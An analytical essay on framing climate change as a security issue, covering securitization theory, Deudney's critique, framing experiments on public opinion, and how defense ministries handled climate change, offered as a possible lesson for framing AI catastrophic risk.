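# Climate change as a security issue: what the framing did to climate policy, and what it suggests for AI catastrophe

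## What it means to treat climate change as a security issue

Governments have mostly handled climate change through environmental, energy and economic policy, by negotiating emissions targets, taxing or regulating fuels, and subsidizing alternatives. Since the late 1980s, and far more often since 2007, ministers, generals, scientists and campaigners have also called it a threat to national or international security, comparable to war or terrorism. Many of them hoped that describing it this way would speed up cuts in emissions. Critics thought it would do nearly the opposite, by handing the problem to soldiers and border guards. Some governments and campaigners now talk about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence in the same way and with a similar hope, so it matters which side was right about climate change.

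Treating climate change as a security issue can mean different things for mitigation and adaptation. Mitigation means reducing the cause of a risk, in this case by cutting greenhouse gas emissions, as when a utility replaces a coal plant with a wind farm. Adaptation means preparing for the effects without reducing the cause, as when a navy raises the sea wall around one of its bases. *The collective securitisation of climate change* (Morsut and Rhinard, 2025) defines it as adjusting to current or expected climate change and its effects. Most countries need both. But the sea wall protects only the base, while each tonne of carbon dioxide the navy avoids emitting helps every coastline a little. An institution whose job is to protect one country therefore has a reason to prefer adaptation, whatever its staff think about the climate.

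### Securitization

Scholars call the process by which something becomes a security issue securitization, a term from the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver compared saying "security" to making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship, because in each case saying the words performs an act. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Wæver was writing with Cold War Eastern Europe in mind, where governments used the word to shut down political change. In 1998 he, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method of analysis in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The three became the core of what other academics call the Copenhagen School.

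An invented case shows the four parts of their account. A defense minister tells parliament that rising seas threaten the survival of a low-lying country, and that the government must be able to seize coastal land without the usual hearings. The minister is the securitizing actor. The country is the referent object, the thing said to be in danger. Parliament is the audience, and the power to skip the hearings is the exceptional measure. If parliament agrees, the issue leaves normal politics and securitization is complete. If it doesn't, the minister has made only a securitizing move, a term that Floyd's *Security and the Environment* (2010) takes from the school. According to De Wilde, politicization gets an issue onto the agenda, and securitization "gives it top priority on that agenda".

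This theory is about the security label and its effects, whether or not the threat is real. A parliament may refuse emergency powers even though the seas are rising, or grant them against a danger that does not exist. Someone can therefore accept all of climate science and still think it a mistake to label climate change a security issue.

The choice of referent object, meaning whatever is to be protected, matters a great deal for policy. It can be a state, individual people wherever they live (human security), or humanity as a whole (macrosecuritization). Wæver was sceptical of anything other than the state; he thought that "individual security" and "global security" had no tradition of practice behind them and borrowed their meaning from national defense. Detraz and Betsill (2009), in *Climate change and environmental security*, find two ways of talking in climate diplomacy. Environmental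 conflict concerns groups fighting over scarce resources, while environmental security concerns the harm that a changing environment does to people's everyday lives. People who worry about conflict tend to ask for short-term measures, adaptation and a role for the military. Worry about everyday harm leads more naturally to cutting emissions, since only that protects everybody.

The best-known argument of the conflict type is that climate change is a "threat multiplier", meaning that warming worsens existing causes of conflict, such as poverty or a weak government, but does not cause war by itself.

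### What the two sides expected

Advocates argued that treating climate change as a security issue can mobilize support for action. Buzan, whom Wæver quotes, wrote that national security "has an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization". Maertens, a political scientist who studies the UN, explains that peace and security often trump other considerations, so a problem that acquires the label often gets more attention and resources. Advocates also hoped to gain new allies, since a conservative legislator who ignores environmentalists might listen to an admiral.

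Early on, this seemed to work. In 1990 Sam Nunn, the chairman of the US Senate's Armed Services Committee, persuaded Congress to adopt a $200 million proposal for using military facilities in environmental monitoring and research. Al Gore, then a senator, called for a "strategic environment initiative", a name that echoed Reagan's missile defense program. But Nunn's money went to measurement and research inside the defense establishment. Wæver observed that after 1989 security institutions, lacking an enemy, took up the environment partly to stay relevant and keep their analysts employed.

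The classic statement of the opposite view is Daniel Deudney's "The Case against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security", published in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and condensed for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the following year. National security has traditionally meant protection from organized violence, and Deudney argues that environmental harm differs from such violence in four ways.

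- Plenty of things kill people without being security threats. Disease, accidents and earthquakes do, and if everything that lowers human well-being counts, the word stops meaning anything.
- There is little that is national about pollution. It often ignores borders, and where it does not, the culprits and the victims live in the same country.
- Somebody plans an invasion. Environmental damage is a side effect of other activities, and hardly anyone sets out to cause it.
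- Armies are secretive, hierarchical and centralized, and they train their people to kill and destroy. Repairing the environment means changing how everyone builds houses, farms, treats waste and designs factories.

These complaints are not equally strong. The complaint about deaths is mostly about keeping the meaning of "security" precise, and anyone who believes in human security can reject it. The complaint about organizations should worry an advocate, because it is a prediction that a defense ministry given the problem will do the parts it knows how to do.

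Deudney accepts that the label might bring urgency, and even a willingness to make sacrifices. But he objects that urgency fades because people want a crisis to end, and that "crash" solutions are often bad ones. His example is the American response to the energy crisis of the 1970s, which included a synthetic fuel program and complicated price controls. The example is somewhat selective, since the same crisis led Congress in 1975 to pass fuel-economy standards for cars, which long outlasted the panic.

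Treating environmental damage as a national threat can also direct blame at other countries. Deudney argues that national feeling draws its strength from memories of war and depends on distinguishing friend from foe, whereas in environmental matters "we" are the enemy. Americans who learn to see pollution as a national threat may get angrier about deforestation in Brazil than about centuries of deforestation in North America. That makes treaties harder to reach and lets people avoid responsibility at home. At an absurd extreme, he adds, it could become an excuse for intervening in other countries.

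Deudney also doubted that environmental decline would lead to wars between states. He argued that trade lets countries get resources without conquest, that dams on shared rivers are so easy to attack that both neighbors have a reason to keep the peace, and that a country ruined by environmental collapse is too weak to attack anyone. States also could not easily use force against a country that refused to join a climate agreement, because any country industrialized enough to be a major polluter is hard to coerce. But he thought resource wars would become a little more likely if enough people came to think in these terms. The threat-multiplier argument avoids much of this criticism because it requires only violence within fragile states, not wars between states. His points about blame and about which organizations get the job still apply to it.

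Other scholars raised further objections. Richard Moss warned that the security label would lead the state to centralized responses, which suit an armed attack but are poorly suited to most environmental problems. Wæver thought that "security" is by nature defensive and protects the status quo, which is awkward when the status quo is the problem. Even Buzan, who had given the best short statement of the case for the label, ultimately preferred to make producers, consumers and tax collectors count environmental costs rather than give governments emergency powers "derived from an analogy with war".

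### The framing from 1977 to 2026

- 1977 to 1983: Lester Brown of the Worldwatch Institute, a research group in Washington, publishes *Redefining National Security*. In 1983 Richard Ullman makes a similar case in the journal *International Security*.
- 1986 to 1989: a burst of writing. The reading list in *On the Threshold*, Thomas Homer-Dixon's 1991 article on environmental change and conflict, includes Jessica Tuchman Mathews's "Redefining Security" and Norman Myers's "Environment and Security", both from 1989. Scientists in 1988 describe climate change as a threat "second only to a global nuclear war", a moment that Allan (2017), in *Second Only to Nuclear War*, puts at the center of his account of how the subject rose up the international agenda.
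- 1991 to 2000: the US National Security Strategy mentions environmental security for the first time in 1991. The Clinton administration then creates offices for the subject; a Wilson Center report of the period lists one each at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the State Department.
- 2001 to 2009: the George W. Bush administration lets the subject drop. Think tanks keep it alive, and CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) traces the ideas behind that institute's own "Natural Security" program back to the first wave of this literature, with Mathews and Deudney as its two sides.
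- 2007 to 2008: a panel of retired American generals and admirals popularizes the phrase "threat multiplier", the UN Security Council holds its first debate on climate change, and the European Union adopts the phrase.
- 2021: NATO agrees an action plan on climate change and security. Russia vetoes a Security Council resolution on the subject.
- 2025 to 2026: the second Trump administration abandons the framing, and its National Security Strategy rejects climate policy as an ideology. The European Union keeps the framing.

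### Three tests

The school's own standard of success does not help much in judging whether the advocates or Deudney had it right. *Securitisation and the Environment* points out that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde did not think anyone had successfully securitized the environment at the global level, because the attempts never left ordinary politics. Maria Julia Trombetta disagrees, and counts a securitizing move as successful if it resulted in policies. Her criterion is more useful for anyone who cares about warming. If a carbon tax passed by an ordinary vote after a campaign about security, it would be a success for the advocates but a failed securitization under the 1998 definition.

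The first question is whether emissions policy changed, for example through a carbon price, a closing date for coal plants or a stricter target. Speeches, strategy documents and sea walls do not count.

One worry is redirection, a shift of attention, money or authority away from the cause of a risk and toward its effects or toward rival states. Floyd recommends asking who benefits. She concludes that in the Clinton years policy never matched the rhetoric, and that the administration gained more from environmental security than the American people did. She also infers that the administration wanted this, which needs more evidence, since governments fail to deliver for many reasons. Her question is still useful. Morsut and Rhinard suggest other signs. When officials treat climate change as a threat, higher authorities and often the military take charge, whereas when they treat it as a risk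 to manage, scientists gain influence and the tools are models, guidelines and assessments. Olaf Corry calls this second approach "riskification" and offers it as a rival description.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the same policies would have happened without the framing. Even if the governments that talk most about climate security also cut emissions fastest, the talk may not have caused the cuts. A government with a strong green party, worried voters and no coal industry to protect is likely to cut emissions and also to raise climate change in every forum it belongs to, including those that deal with security. In that case, the talk reflects concern that already existed.

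The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A government that cannot pass a carbon tax may turn to the language of defense as a result, and security talk will then accompany weak policy without having caused it. Some of the talk may have little to do with emissions. Arias (2022), in *Who Securitizes?*, argues that states are likely to use the frame at the UN when it would help them control the agenda, and that states with a material interest in the issue are less likely to use it. France and Britain have permanent seats on the Security Council and less influence than they once had, and Arias writes in a shorter piece that shoring up the Council's authority matters more and more to them. Both countries also have fairly ambitious climate policies. Concern for the climate and concern for the Council would lead them to give much the same speeches, so nobody can tell their motive from the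 speeches alone.

Scholars disagree about whether security framing was present even in a past case like ozone depletion, which makes it hard to judge whether the framing mattered. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Greening of National Security?* reports the political scientist Marc Levy's view that the American response to the thinning of the ozone layer in the late 1980s worked so well partly because people saw it as a "public health and chemical hazard problem" and not as a security threat. He thought a security alarm might have drawn attention to the costs of acting as well as to the danger. Trombetta, looking at the same episode, finds environmental groups making the security case to get states to act together.

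Researchers can get some evidence of the framing's effect by checking whether policy changed after the framing arrived in a way that earlier trends did not predict. Experiments give better evidence because researchers randomly choose who hears the security argument, so they do not have to worry that those people already cared more about the climate. But these experiments measure opinion, and a change in opinion may not lead to a change in law.

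## Whether security arguments won public support for cutting emissions

Advocates of making the security argument to the public were counting on people to believe that climate change threatens their country, and to support cutting emissions as a result. Since about 2011 researchers, mostly in the United States, have tested this by randomly assigning people to read different short texts and then asking for their opinions. The texts fairly often changed what people believed about climate change but rarely raised support for cutting emissions. The main exception is the argument about dependence on foreign energy, which gives people a reason to want wind farms even if they doubt climate science.

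### Belief moved more than policy support

An experiment by McCright, Charters and colleagues, reported in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames* (2016), shows the gap between belief and support most clearly. In early 2014 they recruited 1,591 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each person one of ten invented news articles. Every article mentioned a recent report by the UN's climate science panel and said that many scientists and policymakers wanted to cut emissions. Most versions added about 300 words arguing that cuts would be good for the economy, national security, Christian stewardship of the earth, or public health. Half the versions ended with a 142-word summary of climate deniers' claims.

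People who read the security argument rated the effect of emission cuts on national security a full point higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people who read only the basic article. With the denial text attached, the gain was 0.66. So readers understood the argument, and many accepted it. But the security argument had no detectable effect on a six-question index of support for cutting emissions. Only the economic argument raised that score. The sample was more liberal than the country, which left less room for support to rise. These results are consistent, since someone can agree that cutting emissions would help the navy and still think a carbon tax costs too much.

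*A call to arms for climate change?* (Motta, Ralston and Spindel, 2021) found a similar result using a soldier as the messenger. In May 2019, 1,702 American adults read a short opinion piece, also invented. It was attributed to either a climate scientist writing in *Scientific American* or a soldier with ten years' service writing in the *Military Times*, and it discussed either environmental damage or national security. A control group read about the history of baseball. Everyone then answered questions about whether humans cause warming, how dangerous it is, and whether they supported four policies: limits on power plant emissions, an international agreement on carbon, tax incentives for companies, and tougher fuel-efficiency standards.

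The main finding was among the most conservative readers. Of those who read the soldier's piece on national security, 38% said that humans cause warming, compared with 16% in the control group, and 31% thought warming very or extremely dangerous, compared with 19% in the control group.

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model, and the published coefficients are enough to reproduce them. The model works in log-odds, a scale on which effects can be added up and then converted into a probability. For the most conservative reader in the control group the sum is 2.66 − 4.31 = −1.65, which converts to 16%. The soldier's security piece adds −0.47 for every reader and a further 1.63 for the most conservative, which gives −0.49, or 38%. The same arithmetic works for the other articles and for the index of policy support:

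| Article the most conservative readers saw | Say humans cause warming | Support for the four policies (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 16% | 0.51 |
| Scientist on the environment | 32% | 0.52 |
| Soldier on the environment | 31% | 0.49 |
| Scientist on national security | 37% | 0.53 |
| Soldier on national security | 38% | 0.50 |

Most of the 22-point gain came from reading any article about climate change instead of one about baseball. A scientist's article making the usual environmental argument accounted for 16 of those points. Writing about security added another five to seven, and it made almost no difference whether the author was a soldier. That addition could be chance, since the coefficients differ from each other by less than their standard errors, which are about 0.7. Only the soldier's security article differed from the control group at the usual 5% level, which Motta and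 colleagues emphasize, but this does not show that it beat the other three articles.

Security arguments hardly changed support for climate policy. This somewhat surprised Motta and colleagues, who suggest it may be because climate policy is technical and because the articles in their study did not recommend any particular measure. The second explanation is reasonable, but another team included a recommendation and still found little effect.

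### Who delivers the message

Researchers became interested in the messenger partly because of a 2012 experiment by Myers, Nisbet and colleagues, who presented climate change as a risk to the environment, public health or national security and asked readers how the text made them feel. The security text produced the least hope and the most anger. According to Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, the anger rose among people who already doubted or dismissed climate change. Myers and colleagues had not expected this, and guessed that these readers resented academics telling them about national security.

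Bolsen and colleagues therefore varied the source of the message. In July 2018 they gave 1,850 Mechanical Turk respondents one of ten versions of an appeal for more energy efficiency and renewable energy. Half the versions cited threats to the environment. The other half warned that droughts and flooding threatened the security of the United States, and that migration could bring conflicts over land or water that might end in war. The researchers attributed each argument to military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders, climate scientists or no particular source, so about 185 people read each version.

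Military leaders made the security threat more believable. Republicans who read the security appeal without a named source rated the threat 2.09 on a five-point scale, and those who read it from military leaders rated it about half a point higher. But citing military leaders raised Republicans' support for laws promoting efficiency and renewables by an estimated 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.36, which is no evidence of an effect. It did not raise support in the whole sample either.

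Republican politicians did a little better than generals, though apparently not because of the security argument. Republican readers' support for the laws rose by about half a point when Republican leaders made the environmental appeal, but by only 0.18 when the same leaders made the security appeal. A campaigner who could get Republican leaders to call for renewable energy would therefore have little need for the security argument. Without a named source, the security appeal did no better than the environmental one among Republicans (4.55 against 4.76) or among Democrats (6.43 against 6.45), whose support was already close to the top of the scale.

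The security message seems to have backfired when some messengers delivered it. Support for the laws fell when the message came from climate scientists, and readers became less convinced that climate change was happening at all when it came from Democratic leaders. These results need some caution, because the study uses one-tailed tests, which make it easier to call a result significant, and compares eight combinations of source and message on seven outcomes. That is 56 comparisons before splitting the sample by party, and at a 10% threshold at least five or so should look significant by luck. The drop in support caused by scientists also did not appear in the soldier experiment, where the scientist's piece on security did about as well as the soldier's.

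The Center for Climate & Security (2019), which works on climate change as a security problem, summarized the study as showing that trusted sources can persuade audiences who might otherwise be sceptical. That fairly describes the effect on beliefs about the threat, but the study is less encouraging about the prospects for new laws.

These articles were all invented. Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, used text closer to what officials had written. In March 2015 they collected 1,053 usable responses from Americans who had read a paragraph from the Defense Department, the UN refugee agency or the National Academy of Sciences, or had read nothing. Half of the readers saw the name of the source. Participants then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10 and ranked it against five other issues, including terrorism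 and nuclear weapons.

None of the paragraphs had an overall effect. Some made Republicans and people on the right rate climate policy as *less* important, and the differences between the parties tended to be larger when readers saw the source. With about 150 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect, so it is better evidence against a large gain than against a small one.

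The Defense Department text lists food shortages, disputes over refugees and natural disasters, then says the department will "keep pace with a changing climate" through "assessment, analysis, and adaptation". It does not mention emissions. A reader could sensibly conclude that the Pentagon was already dealing with the problem. Much of what defense ministries publish likewise argues only for adaptation, and such arguments are unlikely to raise support for cutting emissions.

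### Dependence on foreign energy

Gainous and Merry (2022) argue in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue* that earlier studies got inconsistent results because "national security" covers several different arguments. They separated three: instability abroad, localized threats, and dependence on foreign energy. Energy dependence had the strongest effect in their survey experiment, but the effect was positive for Republicans and negative for Democrats. In an evenly divided electorate, the two could roughly cancel out. Gainous and Merry conclude that the argument must be aimed at particular audiences to avoid backfiring.

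*Green Protectionism in the Eyes of the Beholder* (Park, 2024), a workshop draft, may explain why an argument for cleaner energy would put Democrats off. In the study, about 2,060 Americans read about a $5,000 tax credit for buying an electric car. Some also read that at least 45% of the car's components had to be American, and some of these were told that relying on foreign suppliers was a security risk. Compared with people who read only about the tax credit, the security group rated the policy's benefit to national security 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale. Their support for the credit was 0.02 lower, and the standard error makes a gain of more than about 0.17 unlikely.

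Among the people most worried about the environment, support was lower whenever the credit favored American manufacturers, whatever reason was given. They may have suspected that the policy was not really about the climate. This finding is only indirect evidence about climate messages, because Park's security argument was for buying American, not for cutting emissions. But it suggests that the security argument may put off people who already agree with its advocates, a risk the advocates seldom considered.

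Energy arguments have done better when the policy plainly reduces imports. McCright and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Lockwood in which an appeal to energy security raised support for expanding renewables more than an appeal to climate change did. The energy-security appeal made no difference to support for energy-efficiency rules or for financial help to developing countries. The aid result makes sense, since a solar farm in Kenya does nothing for energy supply at home. The efficiency result is harder to explain, because using less energy also means importing less.

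The recent European experiments are probably the most useful for policy, because they name specific measures. Ahonen, Leino and Tiihonen (2025), in *Framing climate policy around energy independence enhances acceptance and perceived effectiveness*, gave Finns one of three justifications for an emissions trading system for road traffic, which would put a price on the carbon in vehicle fuel. The energy-independence justification made people more likely to accept the system and to think it would work. This is one of the few cases in which a security argument raised support for an unpopular kind of climate policy. However, Finns may find the argument unusually persuasive because their country has a long border with Russia.

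A broader test points to a smaller effect. Lindahl, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *How framing and crisis saliency can reshape political coalitions*, ran an experiment in six European countries. They had published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Respondents judged identical proposals, introduced as either climate policy or energy-security policy. On average, support did not differ significantly between the two, but the effect varied according to which crisis respondents considered most important. A campaigner would therefore do about as well with either argument, unless she knew which voters she was addressing.

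Dependence on foreign energy is as good an argument for domestic coal and gas as for wind, a drawback that none of these experiments measures. After 2022, European governments cited that dependence to justify new gas terminals as well as renewables.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the teams comparing the security message with different things. The message looks powerful next to an article about baseball, but it has little or no advantage over an ordinary article about the environment or the same proposal presented as climate policy. The second kind of comparison matters more to advocates, who were going to talk about climate change anyway and only had to choose a message.

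Party affects the results too. Democrats often support climate policy so strongly that no message can raise their support much, and Republicans take into account who is speaking. In most of these studies, the average effect on the public combines groups that moved by different amounts, sometimes in opposite directions.

McCright and colleagues also found that a 142-word text denying climate change lowered support for emission cuts. Their coefficients imply a loss of about 0.64 points on the seven-point scale for an extremely conservative reader, 0.28 for a moderate, and roughly nothing for an extreme liberal. Among conservatives, the denial text lowered support by more than a 300-word text about national security raised it. Outside the laboratory, Americans heard a great deal of denial, often from politicians they trusted.

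### From one text to years of speeches

These experiments are good evidence of how a text affects opinion in the next few minutes, but advocates wanted to know whether years of speeches by presidents, generals and ministers had changed what the public would support.

The experiments probably exaggerate the effect of security arguments in some ways. Motta and colleagues point out that people answered immediately after reading, whereas in ordinary life they forget most messages within days and hear conflicting ones. The experiments also used messengers that campaigners did not have, since no Republican leadership was calling for renewable energy on security grounds in 2018. Much of the real rhetoric came from Democratic administrations, and Bolsen and colleagues found that Democratic leaders were poor messengers for it.

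These studies could also understate the effect. Hearing security arguments repeatedly might persuade people even if reading one article doesn't, especially if the repetition changes what journalists and party leaders say. The participants had also all heard about the subject before. Retired generals had been making the argument since 2007, and by 2015 the White House's National Security Strategy listed climate change as a threat. If the arguments had already persuaded everyone they could, an experiment that gave people one more article would find no effect, even though the arguments had worked.

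I doubt this accounts for much, because polls from the period show no sign that the public was persuaded. Singh and Swanson cite a 2014 Gallup poll in which Americans ranked climate change among the least worrying of 15 issues. Bolsen and colleagues cite a later survey in which 95% of liberal Democrats, but only 40% of conservative Republicans, believed that human-caused climate change was real. The figures might have been worse without the security argument, but it clearly had not persuaded most conservatives.

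The experiments also don't cover policymakers. A senator on a defense committee hears about flooded bases over many meetings from the officers who run them, and can vote for funding the public never notices. The security argument could therefore influence policy even if it does little to persuade voters, though the resulting policy would depend on what the officers ask for.

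## What defense ministries did with climate change

Most governments periodically publish a national security strategy or defense white paper, in which they list the dangers they expect and sometimes how they plan to respond. Climate change got onto these lists fairly easily, but officials wrote mostly about the effects their forces should prepare for and much less about the causes of warming.

### What the ministries wrote

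*Navigating External and Existential Threats* (Vogler 2024) examined the largest collection of these documents, 310 strategies that 93 countries published between 2000 and 2020. Before 2008, 14% of the strategies written by defense ministries or general staffs mentioned climate change, compared with 43% of those written for the government as a whole. From 2008 to 2020, 73% of all strategies did, and defense ministries were only slightly behind the rest. The governments of some poorer countries raised the subject early. Mongolia's did so in 1998, and Burkina Faso's gave it a full page in 2004, three years before retired American officers made the term "threat multiplier" famous.

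Anyone who only wanted ministries to list climate change as a threat got that, but much of what the ministries wrote about it was thin. About a quarter of the strategies that include it (40 of 161) call it a danger without describing any of its effects. In its 2020 white paper, Slovenia's defense ministry added it to the end of a passage about failing states, terrorism, crime and illegal migration, as "another factor influencing the development of the security situation". Only about 1% of the strategies refer to threats to the country's own bases or operations. Vogler found this surprising because some armed forces have begun to publish separate climate strategies that discuss those threats at length.

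Another of Vogler's studies, *Tracking climate securitization* (2023), compares documents from defense ministries with those from other ministries in the same 39 countries. It covers 70 publications that defense ministries or armed forces had written alone since 2013, and 50 nationally determined contributions, the climate pledges that countries submit under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Ministries of environment, energy or foreign affairs write the pledges, and defense ministries take no part.

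| | Climate pledges | Defense publications |
|---|---|---|
| Include direct effects such as floods or drought | 84% | 74% |
| Include migration, conflict or other human reactions | 12% | 43% |
| Omit human causes, among documents that include climate change | 0% | 63% |
| Average share of statements placing the effects in the past or present | 70% | 52% |

Of the 52 defense publications that mention climate change, 33 do not refer, even indirectly, to people causing it. Those 33 describe effects such as worsening storms but not the role of power stations.

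Migration and conflict appear far more often in defense ministries' documents than in the pledges, but those documents still contain at least four times as many passages on storms, floods and other direct effects. Vogler's summary that defense departments "focus particularly on" the "indirect consequences" of climate change is true only by comparison with other ministries.

Michael Brzoska, a peace researcher in Hamburg, had earlier asked what governments expected their soldiers to do about climate change. His *Climate change and military planning* (2015) sorted 53 official documents from 38 countries, published between 2001 and 2013, into six possible futures for armed forces and a seventh category for governments that saw no connection. In a revised version, *Climate change and planning for the military* (2020), he reports that disaster relief was by far the most common expectation, with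 38% of the 79 mentions he counted. Only 6% concerned a greater need to fight wars, and that share did not grow over the period, even after the intense debate of 2007 and 2008.

Two of Brzoska's labels are easy to misread. He counted a document as favoring a "leaner" military if it gave priority to mitigation, even if it didn't propose a smaller army, because he reasoned that the money would have to come from other spending. He counted a document as favoring a "greener" military if it stressed adaptation. The "leaner" share is therefore the closest measure in his data of how many governments put cutting emissions first. It was 15% overall and roughly doubled after 2008, but converting the percentages back into counts gives a rise from three mentions to seven.

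Governments that rated climate change as a potentially large or major threat put mitigation first more often (22% to 23% of mentions) than governments that thought it negligible (6%), as the advocates would have predicted. But this compares about seven mentions with one. It also doesn't show which came first, since a government that already wants to cut emissions has good reason to describe the threat as serious. Brzoska concluded that climate change mostly gave military planners "an additional justification for continuing established paths".

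A newer and smaller review suggests that this has changed only a little. *Climate Change as a Threat to Security* (Schultheiß and Künzel 2026), written for the German environmental and development group Germanwatch, covers strategies and official statements from Germany, Britain, Norway, the Philippines, Kenya and Vanuatu, and from six international bodies including NATO and the African Union. Schultheiß and Künzel found that governments still think mainly about the stability of the state, and that armed forces increasingly regard climate change as an operational problem that strains their capacity. Governments did propose more climate action, "especially adaptation, but also mitigation". Vogler contributed to the review, so it is not independent confirmation of his work, and the choice of countries depended partly on which documents were available in English. The review also included foreign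 policy strategies and climate risk assessments, which may be why mitigation comes up more than it does in texts by defense ministries alone.

### The organizational explanation

Vogler uses organizational theory to explain the difference between ministries. The theory treats a ministry as a collection of roles and routines that changes slowly. Officials notice a new problem through their existing procedures, turn it into questions they know how to decide, and tend to prefer answers that bring their ministry tasks and money. They need not be cynical to do this, since an officer who has spent twenty years moving troops by helicopter will naturally think of using helicopters to respond to floods.

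Defense ministries can focus on the effects of climate change rather than its causes because the harm comes in stages. Power stations and cars emit carbon dioxide, the planet warms, a harvest fails, some people leave and others may fight over what remains. Environment and energy ministries can act on the early stages through regulations and subsidies, while an army's tools become useful only near the end. A defense ministry that emphasized emissions would gain no new responsibilities and would draw attention to its own fuel consumption. Deudney predicted much the same in 1990, based on what armies are trained to do.

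The explanation is plausible, but the comparison with climate pledges is weaker evidence for it than the table suggests. Pledges are about emissions, and countries write them to meet set requirements. Vogler also counted hints as references to human causes, such as Albania's remark that its emissions per head are less than a quarter of those in rich countries. Almost any pledge would contain such a hint, whoever wrote it, and 22 of the 50 were counted only because of hints. A defense white paper covers everything from terrorism to recruitment, and an environment ministry given two paragraphs in one for climate change might leave out the cause too.

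A fairer test would compare defense ministries' strategies with whole governments' strategies and check which ones mention the human cause of climate change. Vogler's larger collection contains both. He reports how often each kind refers to climate change, and the rates hardly differ after 2007, but he does not report whether the two kinds differ in mentioning the human cause.

Some of his smaller findings rest on very little data. For instance, he argues that defense ministries express more certainty about migration and conflict than other ministries do (64% against 50%). But only six of the 50 pledges mention those subjects, in perhaps ten passages altogether, so different wording in one or two sentences could have closed the gap.

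The documents Brzoska studied support the theory better. If ministries see climate change in terms of the jobs they already have, countries that send forces around the world should have different worries from countries that do not. Brzoska found roughly this pattern. Threats to military bases and a greater need for war-fighting forces came up only in documents from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Other governments mostly expected their soldiers to do more disaster relief, which many armies already do.

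Organizational theory explains sudden change less well. NATO gave climate change almost no attention at its 70th anniversary in 2019, but featured it prominently in its 2022 Strategic Concept. NATO was still a defensive alliance with much the same tasks, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had just given it good reason to focus on other things. Floyd (2025), in *NATO and Climate Change*, credits the shift mainly to Jens Stoltenberg, then the secretary general, who used a broad reform of the alliance to push it through.

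Stoltenberg's agenda also fits the theory poorly because it went beyond adaptation. According to NATO (2022), leaders had committed to improving their understanding of the subject, moving towards cutting military emissions, and adapting their forces. An article on the academic website E-International Relations, which compares the American, British, Chinese and Russian militaries, goes further and calls reducing their carbon footprints the most immediate activity for armed forces. It finds the Americans and British active in this, is less definite about China, and considers it unlikely in Russia.

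### What NATO members did after writing it down

Vogler checked how far such commitments went by reading 52 strategies that NATO members had published since 2015 and then looking closely at five countries. Strategies in English were available for 27 of the 31 members, and all 27 acknowledged climate change or other environmental problems. Five of the 27 (Bulgaria, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Spain) announced no specific measures in these documents. Nineteen of the other 22 planned to adapt to direct effects, mostly through disaster relief, and 14 planned some mitigation, which Vogler defines to include environmental protection as well as emission cuts.

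Fourteen of 27 is more than the theory predicts, but the details are less impressive. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed Canada's defense minister to support the government's effort to cut emissions, and in its 2017 defense policy Canada promised a 40% cut from 2005 levels by 2030, "excluding military fleets". France set reduction targets for its buildings and civilian vehicles but left out aircraft and ships. Estonia's defense ministry was the most candid, stating in bold type that it would take climate objectives into account only where they did not conflict with national defense needs.

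A prime minister can evidently order a defense ministry to address emissions, and the ministry then has a good deal of say over what the order covers. This modified version of Vogler's explanation fits the evidence better than the claim that defense ministries avoid the subject.

Canada also shows how climate arguments can be used to justify spending that has other causes. Vogler counts as climate adaptation the more than 26 billion Canadian dollars that Canada is spending until 2042 on far north capabilities for NORAD, its joint air defense command with the United States. Melting ice does make the Arctic easier to reach. But the government would want to detect Russian bombers and missiles even if the ice were stable, so it is hard to see this as climate spending. If it is, it is far larger than anything else in his five cases and does nothing for the climate.

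Two of the other three countries did smaller and more obviously useful things. Slovenia's defense ministry bought four firefighting planes after severe forest fires in 2022, and intends to lend them to other European countries. Latvia bought helicopters that can also fight wildfires. Estonia, which has had no large disasters, did little of this. One interviewee told Vogler that "they don't feel climate change here".

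These case studies rest on one interview per country, and the sample depends partly on which ministries agreed to talk. Most defense ministries did not answer Vogler's request. Others declined, often saying they had no time because of the war in Ukraine, which may be the best evidence that climate change ranked lower.

### The Pentagon

The United States has the longest record of this kind, and the retired officers who did most to start it wanted emissions cut. In their 2007 report for CNA, a research organization that works for the Navy, they urged the country to help stabilize the climate as well as prepare its forces. The Defense Department focused mainly on preparation. It included climate change in its four-yearly review in 2010, published an adaptation roadmap in 2014 and issued a climate risk analysis in 2021. None of these documents could have capped emissions outside the department,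 which would have required action by Congress or the environmental regulator.

The department did work on its own fuel use. According to Brzoska, the armed forces set targets for saving energy, including in combat operations, installed solar and wind power on bases, and adapted aircraft and warships to run on biofuels. They also began to publish more data on their fuel consumption, which fell about 18%, from 110 million barrels in 2011 to 90 million in 2016. (Brzoska writes "billion", which must be a slip, since the whole world uses only about 35 billion barrels of oil a year.) He warns that the effect of these measures is difficult to separate from that of bringing troops home from Afghanistan.

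Saving fuel appeals even to a general who has no interest in the climate, because fuel costs money and somebody has to carry it to the front, often under fire. This makes the program easier to defend inside the ministry. It also makes it hard to credit the climate argument for the savings, since much of the work would have been worth doing anyway.

Protecting bases is just as easy to justify in military terms. Adaptation was the part of the problem that suited the Pentagon best, but progress has been slow even after more than a decade of strategies. Brzoska reports that official and private studies of the danger from rising seas, done between 2011 and 2016, found that the cost of adapting would be substantial. Hill, of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, writes in *The Climate Threat* that extreme weather and rising seas threaten, or could threaten, more than 1,700 coastal installations.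 She also cites a study which found that two-thirds of the 79 American bases in the Arctic are still unprepared for thawing permafrost and higher seas.

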